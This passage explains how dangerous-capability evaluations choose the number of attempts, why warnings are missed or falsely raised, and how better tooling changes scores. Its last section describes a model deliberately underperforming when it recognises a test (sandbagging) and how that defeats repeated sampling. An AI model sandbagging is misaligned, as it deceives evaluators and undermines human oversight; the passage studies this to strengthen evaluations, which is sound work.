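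The necessary n can vary widely between tests, even for the same two models. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and its Mythos 5 in 88.4%, according to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*. Even in the best case, where all the tasks were equally hard for Opus 4.8, it would have completed only 37% of them in five attempts and 60% in ten, and it would have needed 24 attempts per task to match Mythos 5. On another cybersecurity test the scores were 78.1% and 83.8%, and two attempts by Opus 4.8 might have been enough. An evaluator who chose n from the second test would have greatly underestimated Mythos 5's score on the first. However, Mythos 5 belongs to a different line of models, so the gap between the two may be larger than one would see over a normal testing interval.

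### Missed warnings and false alarms

A buffer only works if a weaker form of the dangerous ability appears first. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that nobody can guarantee this. The weak and strong forms might appear together if both depend on some third ability, or the strong form might follow the weak one before the next test. Rare successes can warn of a jump, but an evaluator who draws 20 samples will almost certainly see none if the success rate is one in 10,000.

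Forecasters could earn some trust by correctly predicting the capabilities of several successor models. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators had no such record, and that there may be few generations of models left to build one. Harmless tasks would help, because evaluators can test old models on them now and compare the results with those of successors that already exist.

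Better tools and prompts can also improve results more than extra attempts do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security test on which GPT-4 Turbo first scored 5%. With better software around it, the same model scored 71% on one attempt and 100% with several. Repeating the original test might have shown some of this improvement, but not on problems the model could solve only with the new software. Evaluators therefore need to improve the setup before they measure what repeated attempts can achieve.

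False alarms mostly come from tests that a model can pass by luck, such as multiple-choice questions. Evaluators can avoid most of them by choosing tasks whose answers are hard to guess and by reading the successful attempts. An unnecessary warning usually does less harm than a missed one, but a test that nearly every model passes by guessing can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

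The hardest case is a model that deliberately does badly when it recognises a test. Suppose it completes a task 20% of the time when it tries. If it holds back in a random 90% of runs, its measured success rate is 2%, and 149 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. If it recognises the test and holds back every time, no number of attempts will show what it can do.

Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task may force it to show its ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for known software vulnerabilities, where people can supply the examples. It can't work the same way for a kind of vulnerability that only the model has discovered, because nobody would have examples to train it on.
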